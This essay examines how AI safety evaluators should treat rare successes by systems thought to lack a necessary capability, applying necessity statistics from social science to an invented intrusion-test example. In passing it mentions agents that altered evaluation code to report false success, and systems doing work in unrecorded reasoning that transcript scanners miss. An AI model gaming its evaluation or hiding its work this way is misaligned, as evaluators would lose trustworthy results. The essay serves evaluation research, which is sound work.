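# When an AI system succeeds at a harmful task without a capability thought necessary: strict and probabilistic necessity, and how to treat single exceptions

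## What it means to say that a harmful success requires a capability

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a task and scores the result. Safety evaluations cover tasks that could cause harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone build a weapon. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run them to help decide whether a system is fit for release, and under what restrictions.

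Evaluators often base that decision on a claim of necessity. They argue that no system can do the harm without a particular capability, use test results to show that the system in question lacks it, and conclude that the system is safe in that respect. Test data sometimes contain a few runs in which a system that supposedly lacked the capability succeeded anyway. What those runs mean depends on how the evaluators defined success, how they established that the capability was missing, and what they meant by "requires".

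### Runs, graders and transcripts

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, or run. Evaluators run the same task many times because a model's output varies between attempts. The transcript is the full record of a run, including messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the test environment at the end of the run, which may not match the transcript. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

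A program, another AI model or a person grades whether the run succeeded. Programs are fast and consistent, but they tend to reject valid answers in a form nobody expected. AI models can grade open-ended answers, but their verdicts vary and need to be checked against human ones. Human experts are slow and expensive.

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions and uses tools over many steps. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. An evaluation scores the two together, so "the system lacks the capability" is a statement about the pair. A model that cannot do something alone may manage it with better tools.

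A harmful success here is a run in which an AI system completes a test task that stands in for a real harm. Evaluators use such tasks because they do not let systems cause real damage. Many cyber tests, for example, borrow the format of capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants search for a hidden piece of text and submit it as proof that they broke in.

Capability evaluations examine what AI systems can and cannot do, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025). Most capabilities come in degrees, so someone has to choose a threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) notes that evaluators could define the ability to discover software flaws by a test score, by the number of flaws found from a given list, or by comparison with a high-school student. It recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing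 the test, to prevent disputes after the results are in. Saying that a system lacks a capability therefore means that it fell below a threshold someone chose, and some exceptions may disappear if that threshold changes, even if the systems' behavior does not.

### Why evaluators look for bottlenecks

A serious attack takes many skills, and testing an AI system for all of them takes a lot of work. If one skill is indispensable, testing for that skill alone can rule the attack out if the system fails.

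Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to concentrate on critical capabilities, those that would most increase a threat actor's power to do harm. These include bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, and capabilities that let an attacker operate at scale. Which capabilities are critical depends on the attacker. In their running example, software developers employed at a piece of critical infrastructure turn against it. Gekker and colleagues identify the ability to move from one machine to another inside the network as critical for these attackers. General programming skill is not critical, because the developers already have it, and neither is scouting the target from outside. They also acknowledge that a threat may have several paths to harm, which is a reason to be cautious about calling any one capability indispensable.

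The word "bottleneck" has a weaker and a stronger meaning, and people arguing about safety can shift from one to the other. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the weaker one. The Google DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to select seven typical patterns of attack, then used incident data and expert estimates to look for the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and knowledge. They call a stage a bottleneck if it presents significant hurdles. This is a sensible guide to where defenders should spend money, but an attacker with enough patience can work through such a stage or find a way round it.

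*Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (Dul, 2026), a textbook on identifying necessary conditions from data, uses the stronger meaning, in which the outcome does not occur if the condition is absent, and nothing else can compensate. Dul's example is a university that admits nobody without a high-school diploma, however motivated the applicant. In this sense, a harmful success requires a capability only if an AI system cannot succeed without it, whatever else the system has. Evidence that a step is expensive, or that most past attackers took it, does not establish this.

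The stronger meaning matters because of the inability argument, that a system is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires. This usually appears in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The paper distinguishes this from a control argument, which relies on safeguards to stop the system, and from a trustworthiness argument, which relies on the system behaving well although it could do otherwise. It describes inability as the simplest and best understood of the three, and reports that developers at the time largely relied on it, openly or tacitly.

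The argument has two premises:

1. The harm does not occur without capability C.
2. This system lacks capability C.

Capability tests mainly provide evidence about premise 2. Evaluators often assume premise 1, with less scrutiny, when they choose what to test. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a standard procedure in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, first lists the strategies that could lead to an unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them would also be unable to carry out the strategies. This treats the ability to do the tasks as necessary for the strategies. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) explicitly lists among its main assumptions that a system will hardly ever cause the harm in question without the capability to scheme, meaning to pursue goals covertly. Outsiders can challenge such a premise directly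 by searching for counter-examples, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) did.

If premise 1 of an inability argument is false, even a perfect test of premise 2 does not show that the system is unable to cause the harm. A developer who relied on inability alone may also have no safeguards in place.

### Which cell contradicts the claim

Suppose evaluators run twelve AI systems 100 times each on a simulated network-intrusion task. They believe that success requires the ability to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a flaw the system has not encountered before. Seven systems pass a separate test of that ability and five fail. The seven that pass succeed in 194 of their 700 intrusion runs, and the five that fail succeed in 6 of their 500.

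| Invented example | Capability present, on the evaluators' record (7 systems) | Capability absent, on the evaluators' record (5 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | 194 (conforming successes) | 6 (deviant successes) |
| Run fails | 506 | 494 |
| All runs | 700 | 500 |

Only the upper right cell, which holds successes without the capability, can contradict necessity. *Analysis of necessity*, a textbook chapter on qualitative comparative analysis (a method that compares cases by the conditions they share), gives two equivalent definitions. A condition is necessary if it is always present when the outcome occurs, or if the outcome does not occur in its absence. Both definitions require that cell to be empty. On the strict reading, one genuine case there refutes the claim. Whether a looser "almost always" claim should tolerate a few such cases is a separate choice.

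The 506 failures by able systems are not evidence against the claim, although people used to thinking in correlations often treat them as such. A necessary condition need not be sufficient. A system may write a good exploit and still fail because it misreads the network, loses track of its plan or runs out of steps. In a table in the chapter, the condition is present in 60 cases and the outcome in only 37. The other 23 cases weaken the correlation but don't count against necessity, because the condition is present in all 37 cases with the outcome. The chapter's example from political science is the idea that democracy requires a minimum of economic development. A very poor democracy would be a counterexample to that, but a rich dictatorship is not.

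The 494 failures by unable systems are expected if the claim is true, but they support it less than so many failures might seem to. Able systems also fail in 72% of runs, so a failure without the capability may have another cause. Success is still strongly associated with the capability. If the five unable systems had succeeded as often as the seven able ones, they would have had about 139 successes instead of 6. But systems that can write exploits are probably better at most other things too, and general competence could account for much of the gap. Whatever explains the gap, success rates of 28% with the capability and 1.2% without it are compatible with a second, rarer route to the same result.

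A claim can also pass this test and be useless. The chapter's standard example is air, which is necessary for fire but explains almost no fires because it is nearly everywhere. In the invented data, the ability to read the task instructions is presumably necessary for every successful intrusion, but all twelve systems have it, so it cannot support an inability argument. Evaluators need a necessary capability that some systems of interest lack.

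### Two ways of recording absence

The right-hand column depends on someone having recorded the capability as missing. In the invented example, the evaluators relied on a separate test, which gives one verdict per system and applies it to all 100 of that system's runs. Evaluators can instead read the transcript of each run and record whether the system used the capability in that run.

The separate test and the transcript support different claims. The test can show that no system lacking the ability succeeds, while the transcript can show that no run succeeds without using it. Suppose that one of the seven able systems gets into the simulated network without writing any exploit. This counts as a conforming success on the separate test but as an exception on the transcript. The exception is worrying because a system that cannot write exploits might be able to take the same path. Some of the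 194 conforming successes could therefore contain evidence against the necessity claim, and a count based on the separate test alone would miss it.

A model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists refusals scored as failures, missing tools and faulty grading as causes of scores that are too low. In one set of tasks, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's guide treats a score of zero over many runs by a leading model as most often a sign that the task is broken, not that the model is incapable.

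Transcripts are long, and evaluators increasingly search them by machine. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes scanners, small programs that label whether some behaviour appears. One example uses an AI model to read all the messages in a run and mark any refusal as partial or complete, while another searches the output of tools for an error message. CAISI, the AI standards centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used transcript analysis to find cheating in its own evaluations. A scanner for exploit writing would work similarly, but it can only find what the transcript contains, and a system may do part of its work in unrecorded reasoning.

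### Five explanations for six runs

Dul divides the cases in the cell that should be empty into errors, which the analyst should repair or remove, and real exceptions. For AI runs, "error" covers several different things. The six deviant successes in the invented example have five possible explanations, which have different effects on the table.

In a grader error, the run failed but the grader passed it. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that modified the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done. Such a run belongs among the 494 failures.

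**Leakage** means that the system had access to an answer or a shortcut that the task was not meant to offer. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model may pass a test of finding flaws by remembering the task from its training data or by looking up the flaw online. The submitted text is correct, but the run no longer represents success at the harmful task, so it should be removed from the table altogether.

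In a **misclassified absence**, the system had the capability but the separate test missed it. Correcting the error moves all of that system's runs to the other column. If one of the five systems classed as lacking the capability turned out to have it, and had produced two of the six deviant successes, there would be 800 runs with the capability and 400 without. Conforming successes would then number 196 and deviant ones 4.

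**Hidden capability use.** The system used the capability during the run but left no visible sign of it in the transcript. It must therefore have had the capability, so here too the separate test was wrong and the system belongs in the left-hand column. Repeating the capability test with more effort may expose a plain misclassification, but identifying hidden use requires evidence about what happened inside that particular run.

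**Substitute route.** The system lacked the capability and reached the same outcome by a route that does not require it. In qualitative comparative analysis, having several distinct routes to one outcome is called equifinality. This is the only one of the five explanations under which the run stays in the cell that contradicts the claim.

The six runs may not all have the same explanation. Five might result from a single fault in the grader and the sixth from a real substitute route. On the strict reading, the sixth alone would refute the claim.

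## Choosing between "always necessary" and "almost always necessary"

If one of the six exceptions proves real, evaluators can either abandon the claim that intrusion requires exploit writing or weaken it to "almost always requires". Social scientists have argued since the 1990s about how to weaken such claims, because few claims about countries or firms hold without exception. Their proposals can lead to different conclusions from the same table.

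Write C for "the system has the capability" and S for "the run succeeds". The two definitions of strict, or deterministic, necessity given earlier then become

P(C | S) = 1 (the capability is present in every success)

P(S | not C) = 0 (no run without it succeeds)

A single genuine exception makes both equations false. "Almost always necessary" can then mean either that successes rarely lack the capability or that systems lacking it rarely succeed. In the invented example, the capability is present in 194 of 200 successes (97%), and the success rate without it is 6 in 500 (1.2%). One of these figures can change a lot while the other stays the same.

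### Noisy data or a looser claim

We might tolerate an exception either because the claim is "always necessary" but the data are noisy, or because the claim is only "almost always necessary" and so allows some exceptions.

De Souter's *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods* (2024) deals with noisy data. The methods it covers, such as qualitative comparative analysis, treat causes as deterministic and attribute violations to measurement error or to an unmeasured cause that varied between cases. De Souter argues that rejecting a relationship over a single violation is too strict, since any case may be noise, and that accepting it because the data contain no violation is too lenient, since the violating cases may be missing. AI evaluators also face the problem of missing cases when nobody has tried the one tool or prompt that would let a system without the capability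 succeed. On this view, a measure of fit helps to judge whether the strict relationship would hold in clean and complete data.

The looser claim has drawn sharper criticism. Cooper and Glaesser (2016), in *The set theoretic analysis of probabilistic regularities with fsQCA, QCApro and CNA*, quote the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, who called "almost always necessary" an oxymoron. He argued that a condition that is not fully necessary only makes the outcome more likely. He also complained that researchers who used the phrase had no procedure for telling recording errors from real exceptions. Cooper and Glaesser think the phrase is defensible, but they agree that chance can help produce an outcome. To study this, they invent data in which a lottery allocates university places, so applicants who lose do so by chance and not because someone mismeasured them.

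AI runs are like the lottery in this respect, because a model's output varies between attempts. If a system succeeds without writing an exploit in one run out of eighty, the result may be rare but real. Lieberson's colleagues could not rerun a revolution, but evaluators can repeat a run and read the transcript to try to find out whether an exception is an error. Until they have done so, a rule that tolerates exceptions does not separate errors from real successes.

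### Consistency and its benchmarks

The probabilistic version goes back to Dion's *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998). It replaces the 1 in the strict formula with a number c just below 1, so that P(C | S) = c. Someone still has to decide how close to 1 c must be and how many cases are needed to show that it is that close.

Charles Ragin, the sociologist who developed qualitative comparative analysis, offers a way to do both. His *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006) defines the consistency of a necessity claim as the share of cases with the outcome that also have the condition. In the invented example, this share is 0.97. Ragin thinks that as consistency falls below 0.75, it becomes increasingly hard to defend a claim of even a rough relationship.

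A high score on few cases can still mislead. Ragin imagines that all three of the new democracies that adopted parliamentary government later failed. The score is perfect, but it could easily be chance. Most social scientists, he thinks, would find 17 out of 20 more convincing, despite the three exceptions. (His example concerns a sufficient condition, but the arithmetic is the same.)

An exact binomial test shows how strong the evidence is that the true share exceeds a chosen benchmark. The analyst assumes that the true share is no higher than the benchmark and calculates the probability of a result at least as high as the one observed. With Ragin's benchmark of 0.65, the probability of three out of three is 0.65³, or about 0.27, so that result is weak evidence that the true share is higher. The probability of 17 or more out of 20 is about 0.044, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

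Ragin suggests using "almost always" when the share is significantly above 0.80. The 194 successes out of 200 meet that standard, since the probability of a result at least that high would be less than one in a billion if the true share were 0.80. If the true share were 0.95, the probability would be about 0.12, so the data do not establish that the true share is above 0.95, even though the observed share is 0.97.

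The claim would pass with two fewer exceptions. The reclassification supposed earlier left 196 conforming successes and 4 exceptions, which would make the probability about 0.03. The result of a benchmark test can therefore depend on how a single system is classified.

Many researchers skip the test and apply a fixed standard. Vis and Dul (2018), in *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree*, report that a consistency of at least 0.90 is typical. They also cite an earlier suggestion that counterexamples may make up 5% of all cases, rather than 5% of successes. For the 1,200 invented runs, this would permit 60 exceptions. With 194 conforming successes, the consistency would then be only 0.76, and the success rate without the capability would be 12%. Readers need to know whether "95%" in a necessity claim refers to all cases or only to successes.

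All these probabilities also assume that the 200 successes are independent. But the successes come from at most twelve systems, and runs of the same system share its strengths and quirks. If all six exceptions came from one system, the evidence would be closer to one exception in five systems than to six in 200 independent runs.

### Allowing for measurement error

Ragin's test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims necessity. The political scientists Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz, in *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000), instead test a strict claim with an allowance for measurement error. Such a test assumes the claim is true, estimates how many apparent exceptions recording errors alone would produce, and rejects the claim only if the data contain clearly more.

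Suppose that errors by graders and in capability tests would turn 1% of recorded successes into false exceptions. Evaluators should then expect two false exceptions among 200 successes. The probability of six or more would be about 0.016, so evaluators who saw that many would reject strict necessity. If the error rate were 2%, the probability would be about 0.21, and they would not reject it. The table does not contain the error rate, so evaluators have to estimate it separately, for example by checking a random sample of graded runs by hand. They should do so before counting exceptions, because otherwise they could avoid rejecting any claim by choosing a high enough rate.

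The two approaches differ most when data are scarce. If there are only three successes and all three conform, they are too few to establish necessity by Ragin's test, but they give no reason to reject it under a test that presumes necessity. A developer who reports only that the data "are consistent with" necessity may have said very little, because a small evaluation with no exceptions will nearly always be consistent with it.

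### Dul's typicality view

Dul distinguishes three views of necessity. The deterministic view allows no exceptions. The probabilistic view is "if not X, then probably not Y", and he illustrates it with a table whose cell for exceptions is less densely populated than the others. If this only means that the cell has the lowest count, the requirement is very weak. Had the five systems without the capability succeeded in 150 of their 500 runs, the cell for exceptions would still be the smallest of the four, even though these systems would have succeeded more often than those with the capability (30% against 28%).

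His third view, typicality, is determinism with exceptions. Dul borrows it from physics, where some authors describe laws as holding in all but a few cases without giving the exceptions a probability. Once the analyst has dealt with errors, any real exceptions may stay in the table as rare special cases, possibly innovative ones that deserve study, and the claim still applies to all other cases. Dul does not specify how rare the exceptions must be, but he says that many unexplained ones are a reason to reject necessity rather than adopt a more lenient version of it.

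An analyst can also narrow a claim to exclude the exceptions. The online textbook chapter *Theory* uses the example that a person must understand English to read a certain book. Some people read it in translation, so the chapter restricts the claim to readers of the original. Evaluators could similarly restrict their claim to networks without the weakness that the AI system exploited in the exceptional runs. The narrower claim may well be true, but evaluators can't rely on it for the networks it leaves out.

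Typicality works well for a researcher who wants to keep a useful generalization while investigating exceptions to it. But it gives no estimate of how often those exceptions will occur, which is a serious gap for someone who needs that number to make a safety decision.

Dul also mentions Judea Pearl's probability of necessity, which has a confusingly similar name but concerns a single past event. It is the probability that a particular run, in which a system with the capability succeeded, would have failed without the capability. Courts ask this kind of question about causes of injury. A consistency of 0.97 does not measure this probability, because a system that can write exploits may have succeeded in a run where an easier way in was also available.

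### Why consistency depends on the test plan

Suppose the evaluators run the five unable systems five times as often, for 2,500 runs in all, and leave the other seven alone. If the unable systems still succeed in 1.2% of runs, the evaluators should expect 30 exceptions. Consistency then falls from 0.97 to 194/224, or 0.87, which is below the usual standard of 0.90, even though the systems haven't changed.

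The formula shows why. If a is the number of runs with the capability, b the number without it, and r₁ and r₀ the corresponding success rates, then

consistency = a·r₁ / (a·r₁ + b·r₀)

The evaluators choose a and b. Had they run each unable system only 20 times, they would have expected about one exception and a consistency of about 0.99, so testing those systems less would have made the claim look stronger. Consistency also depends on the rate r₁. If better tools doubled the able systems' successes to 388, consistency would rise to 388/394, or 0.98, and the claim would pass the 0.95 benchmark it failed before, even though the systems without the capability would be just as dangerous as they were.

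Cooper and Glaesser (2015), in *Analysing necessity and sufficiency with Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, demonstrate the problem with two imaginary societies. In both, 3,000 of 3,025 adequately nourished mothers have healthy babies. Among poorly nourished mothers, 100 of 1,300 do in the first society and 1 of 13 in the second, which is 7.7% in each. Yet the consistency of good nourishment as a necessary condition is 0.968 in the first society and 0.9997 in the second, because the second has very few poorly nourished mothers.

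Another of their examples is more troubling because the condition that scores well is not a cause. The example assumes that people succeed in a career if and only if they have high cognitive ability. A researcher with no data on ability uses membership of the dominant ethnic group instead. As a necessary condition for success, group membership has a consistency of 0.49 in one dataset and 0.91 in another, only because most of the able people in the second dataset belong to the group. Exploit writing could score well for the same reason. If intrusion depends on long-range planning, and nearly all the good planners tested so far can also write exploits, exploit writing will look almost necessary until someone tests a good planner that can't write them.

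Cooper and Glaesser suggest first ignoring the frequencies and counting each combination of conditions once, provided the evidence for it is good enough. In a textbook example they reanalyse, a condition is present in 45 of 49 cases with the outcome (0.92) but in only three of the four combinations that produce it (0.75). An evaluator can similarly count distinct routes to success. If all 194 successes with the capability followed one route and the six without it followed another, the capability would be present in one of the two routes.

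They bring the frequencies back in a second step, because frequencies matter for policy. Ending malnourishment would reduce the number of unhealthy babies by 97% in one society and 32% in the other. Similarly, a defender who wants to stop most of the intrusions seen so far has good reason to care that 97% of them involved systems able to write exploits.

De Souter also proposes contrapositive coverage, the share of cases without the condition that also lack the outcome. (What she calls plain coverage is Ragin's consistency of necessity.) In the invented example, contrapositive coverage is 494/500, or 0.988. It equals 1 minus the success rate without the capability, and it stays the same when the evaluators add runs in equal proportion for all five systems that lack the capability.

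An overall success rate of 1.2% could mean that each of the five systems succeeds about once in 80 attempts, or that one succeeds in 6% of its runs and the others never do. In the second case, the overall rate would rise if evaluators ran the successful system more often than the rest. They should therefore report the rate separately for each system.

### Whether failures are evidence

The unable systems failed in 494 runs, and contrapositive coverage counts those failures as support for the claim. Political scientists disagreed in 2002 about whether such cases should count. Under Dion's approach, researchers examine only cases where the outcome occurred and check whether the condition was present. According to De Souter, Jason Seawright argued that some cases without the outcome are also relevant. He proposed a method that gives a failure without the condition as much weight as a success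 with it.

The two forms of the strict claim are equivalent, and the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that evidence for one of two equivalent statements must be evidence for the other. He also pointed out the awkward consequence that a white shoe would be evidence for "all ravens are black", because that statement is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven".

Kevin Clarke replied that the two kinds of case cannot in general be equally relevant. In their own reply, *Watching Your Posterior* (2002), Braumoeller and Goertz saw Seawright's method as a fundamental critique of Dion's, Ragin's and their own methods. According to De Souter, they disputed parts of it but agreed that failures without the condition are relevant. She accepts Clarke's objection to equal weights but thinks it does not show that such failures are irrelevant, or even that they count for less.

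In AI evaluations, how much the failures count as evidence depends on how the runs were selected. When evaluators fix the number of runs for each system in advance, only runs by systems without the capability can produce an exception, so those runs test the claim of necessity. Successes by systems with the capability show that the task is possible, which matters because failures at an impossible task would not support the claim. But another thousand such successes would reveal little about what systems without the capability can do.

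Ruling out a rare second route takes many failed runs. If such a route worked 1% of the time, there would still be a 37% chance that 100 runs all failed, and a 0.7% chance that 500 did.

A collection of real attacks is different because investigators usually assemble it from attacks that succeeded, and nobody knows how many attackers without the capability tried and failed. Investigators can calculate consistency from such a record but not the success rate without the capability, so Dion's approach may be the only one available.

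### Capabilities that every system has

A necessary condition is called trivial if it is present nearly everywhere, like air for fire. Ragin gives a less obvious example, the claim that social movements require grievances. This may be true, but people nearly always have grievances, so a lack of grievances hardly ever prevents a movement. An open political climate is a more informative condition because governments often repress movements.

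In the invented example, reading the task instructions has a consistency of 200/200, higher than that of exploit writing. So does any other ability that all twelve systems share, even one unrelated to computer networks.

Near-trivial conditions are harder to spot. In one of De Souter's fictional companies, 200 of 211 employees have a certain combination of competence and challenge at work. Of the 110 motivated employees, 100 have it, so its consistency is 0.91. But 10 of the 11 employees without it are also motivated. The contrapositive coverage is therefore only 1/11, or 0.09, which shows the problem. An evaluation of eleven AI systems with a capability and one without it would carry the same risk. If each system had the same number of runs and the capability made no difference to success, its expected consistency would still be about 11/12, or 0.92, which meets the usual 0.90 standard.

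Analysts have proposed several measures of triviality. Ragin's coverage of a necessary condition is the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome. Cooper and Glaesser also examine a relevance formula by Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann. It divides the number of cases without the condition by the number of cases that lack the condition, the outcome, or both. A low value is meant to indicate triviality. The table applies these measures to the invented example.

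| Measure (invented example) | Exploit writing, original runs | Exploit writing, unable systems run five times as often | Reading the instructions, original runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, P(C given S) | 194/200 = 0.97 | 194/224 = 0.87 | 200/200 = 1.00 |
| Success rate without the capability, P(S given not C) | 6/500 = 1.2% | 30/2,500 = 1.2% | undefined |
| Ragin's coverage, P(S given C) | 194/700 = 0.28 | 194/700 = 0.28 | 200/1,200 = 0.17 |
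| Schneider and Wagemann's relevance | 500/1,006 = 0.50 | 2,500/3,006 = 0.83 | 0/1,000 = 0 |

Ragin's coverage is nearly the same for exploit writing and reading the instructions, because the task is hard for every system. The relevance formula gives them clearly different values, but its results depend on the mix of runs. For Cooper and Glaesser's two societies it gives 0.98 and 0.34, although nourishment has the same effect in both. The success rate without the capability is undefined for reading the instructions, which is appropriate because every system can read them and the evaluation therefore contains no evidence about systems that cannot.

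### Which version to use

An inability argument requires the capability to be strictly necessary, because "almost always necessary" supports only the conclusion that the system will rarely cause the harm. If an exception turns out to be real, the developer has to argue instead that the harm is rare enough to accept, which depends partly on how many times an attacker can try.

Until evaluators have checked the exceptions, they can reasonably claim for now that the capability is always necessary, with an allowance for measurement error, provided the error rate comes from an independent check. This is also the best they can do if they have lost the transcripts, but it should not replace reading transcripts that are available.

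Consistency is useful for describing known successes, such as a collection of past attacks, and for deciding which common route to block first. The person reporting it should choose the benchmark in advance and state how many systems and runs the figure is based on. Comparing consistency between two evaluations makes little sense unless they have a similar mix of runs and similar success rates among able systems.

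The success rate without the capability is the more relevant measure for judging a system that lacks it. In the invented example, this rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 2.6% if the runs are independent and the five systems are alike. If evaluators publish all four cell counts for each system, readers can calculate this rate and every other measure in the table.

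## What one exception shows, and whether to investigate it or count it as noise

A single exception refutes strict necessity by modus tollens. If intrusion requires exploit writing, then no system that lacks this ability succeeds. A system that lacks it has succeeded, so intrusion does not require exploit writing. *Responses to Prima Facie Falsifying Evidence* (2019) gives an early example of this form of argument from Aristotle. Herodotus had suggested that female fish conceive by swallowing the males' milt. Aristotle objected that this would need a passage from the mouth to the uterus, and that dissection reveals none. Because the form is valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that a premise is false.

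In an AI evaluation, the second premise depends on two records, the grader's verdict on the run and the result of the capability test. The exception is genuine only if both are correct. Even a small grading error rate matters when many runs fail. Suppose strict necessity holds in the invented example, so that all 500 runs by the five unable systems failed. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of failed runs would record about five successes, close to the six that the evaluators recorded.

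Nobody in this debate disputes the logic. They disagree about what to do with a recorded exception while its status is unknown.

### Popper's reproducible effect

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is empirical only if some possible observation would contradict it. But Popper (1959), in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, writes that a few stray contrary reports will hardly make us reject a theory, because single occurrences that nobody can reproduce have no significance for science. Refuting a theory requires a reproducible effect and a hypothesis that describes the effect and has passed tests of its own.

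Such a hypothesis can be very modest. To refute "all ravens are black", it would be enough to establish that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo. J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often scientists must actually reproduce an effect before it counts as reproducible, and Popper answered that in some cases they need not reproduce it even once. A visitor who learns that the zoo's white ravens have died can still question witnesses and examine documents.

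For an AI run, the hypothesis might be that this system, with these tools, sometimes gets into the network without writing an exploit. Evaluators can test it by running the system again, but a rare success may take many runs to recur. If the system succeeds in 1 of every 80 runs on average, there is a 78% chance that 20 more runs will all fail, so 20 failures are weak evidence that the original success was spurious. Evaluators would need about 240 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another success.

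The transcript and the final state of the test network can serve the same purpose as Popper's witnesses and documents. Evaluators may also be able to replay the recorded actions on a fresh copy of the network to see whether they produce the same result. A single run can therefore meet Popper's standard if it is well documented, but not if its transcript is lost and it never recurs.

### How much one exception weighs

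Dion's 1998 article, which appeared in Portuguese as *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), uses Bayes' rule to calculate how far each case should change a researcher's mind. He compares strict necessity, under which the condition is present in every case with the outcome, with a rival hypothesis under which it is present in only a share *a* of them. If *p* is the probability that the researcher gives strict necessity at the start, then after *n* cases, all conforming,

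P(strict necessity | n conforming cases) = p / (p + (1 − p)·aⁿ)

Dion applies this to a simplified version of the sociologist Theda Skocpol's thesis that social revolutions occur only when the state is in crisis. He starts by giving even odds to the thesis and to a rival hypothesis that half of all revolutions coincide with a crisis. Observing one revolution with a crisis raises the probability that a crisis is strictly necessary from 0.5 to 0.67. Four in a row raise it to 0.94, and five to 0.97.

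One revolution without a crisis reduces the probability of strict necessity to zero. Such a case has zero probability under strict necessity, so Bayes' rule multiplies by zero however many conforming cases came before. In the invented example, one genuine exception would outweigh all 194 conforming successes.

The number of conforming cases needed depends heavily on the rival hypothesis, which is expressed as the share of cases in which the condition is present. Against a rival of 0.5, a sceptic who gives strict necessity a 10% chance needs eight cases to become 95% confident in it. Against a rival of 0.9, a neutral researcher, who starts from even odds, needs 28, because a condition present in 90% of cases will often produce long unbroken series by luck. For "almost always necessary", the first *p* in the formula above and the first *p* in its denominator are each multiplied by *c*ⁿ, where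 *c* is the share of cases in which the condition should be present. The table shows how many consecutive conforming cases the formula requires for 95% confidence from even odds. The numbers in brackets are from the Portuguese version and differ slightly.

| Share of cases with the condition if the rival is true | Strict necessity | Almost always necessary (c = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 (5) | 5 (5) |
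| 0.8 | 14 (13) | 18 (17) |
| 0.9 | 28 (29) | 55 (52) |

Dion's tables stop at 0.9, but a safety decision may depend on much rarer exceptions. To reach the same confidence in strict necessity against a rival of 0.99, evaluators would need 293 consecutive conforming successes. The invented evaluation recorded only 200 successes.

After an exception, further conforming cases can restore confidence in the "almost always" version, but no number of them can restore strict necessity. If *c* is 0.95 and the rival's value is 0.9, an exception is twice as probable under the rival, so it halves the odds in favour of the "almost always" version. Thirteen further conforming cases restore those odds.

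### What inspecting one case can add

The fall to zero assumes that the exception was recorded correctly. Take a smaller invented evaluation with 20 successes, of which 19 conform and one is a recorded exception. Suppose that strict necessity is true but recording errors turn 2% of successes into apparent exceptions. Under the rival hypothesis, 10% of successes are real exceptions and, to keep the arithmetic simple, there are no recording errors. The probability of these data, leaving out a factor of 20 that is common to both hypotheses, is

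0.98¹⁹ × 0.02 = 0.0136 under strict necessity with recording errors

0.90¹⁹ × 0.10 = 0.0135 under the rival

The 19 conforming successes favour strict necessity by a factor of about five, and the exception favours the rival hypothesis by the same factor. An evaluator who started from even odds would therefore still give strict necessity a probability of 0.50.

Suppose evaluators now examine the exception. If it is genuine, the probability of strict necessity falls to zero. If the grader made a mistake or the system had access to the answer, they discard the case, and Dion's formula gives 1/(1 + 0.9¹⁹), or about 0.88, for the remaining 19 conforming successes. If the system had the capability after all, the case becomes a twentieth conforming success and the probability is 0.89. To raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 without examining the exception, evaluators would need another 24 successes,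 all of them conforming.

Counting alone can also be falsely reassuring. In the main invented example (200 successes, six exceptions), with the same 2% error rate and even odds, the probability of strict necessity is 0.999 if the rival hypothesis is that 10% of successes are real exceptions, but 0.39 if the rival is 3%. The first figure is high because the 10% hypothesis predicts about 20 exceptions, not six, so it mainly shows that exceptions are rarer than 10%. One confirmed exception reduces the probability of strict necessity to zero against either rival.

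A reviewer who judges exceptions one at a time can make a similar mistake. Suppose the reviewer thinks each of the six has an 80% chance of being an error. Dismissing any one of them seems reasonable, but if the six are independent, the chance that they are all errors is only 0.8⁶, or 26%, so strict necessity is probably false. If one fault in the grader caused all six, the chance could be close to 80%. The reviewer has to look at the runs to find out which is nearer the truth.

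### Why an exception may be worth investigating

Dion takes seriously the objection that every law about society has exceptions, which would make strict necessity hardly worth testing. He replies that researchers have to investigate this case by case and cannot settle it by reasoning alone. Chance does not rule out strict necessity either, because a necessary condition only limits which outcomes are possible, and chance can still decide which of them occurs. If an attack strictly requires writing exploits, an AI system that cannot write them might fail in a different way on every attempt, but it would never succeed.

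His main argument is that researchers who expect a few exceptions can miss discoveries, because they may dismiss each exception as an accident. If they held to the strict claim, they would have to ask what happened.

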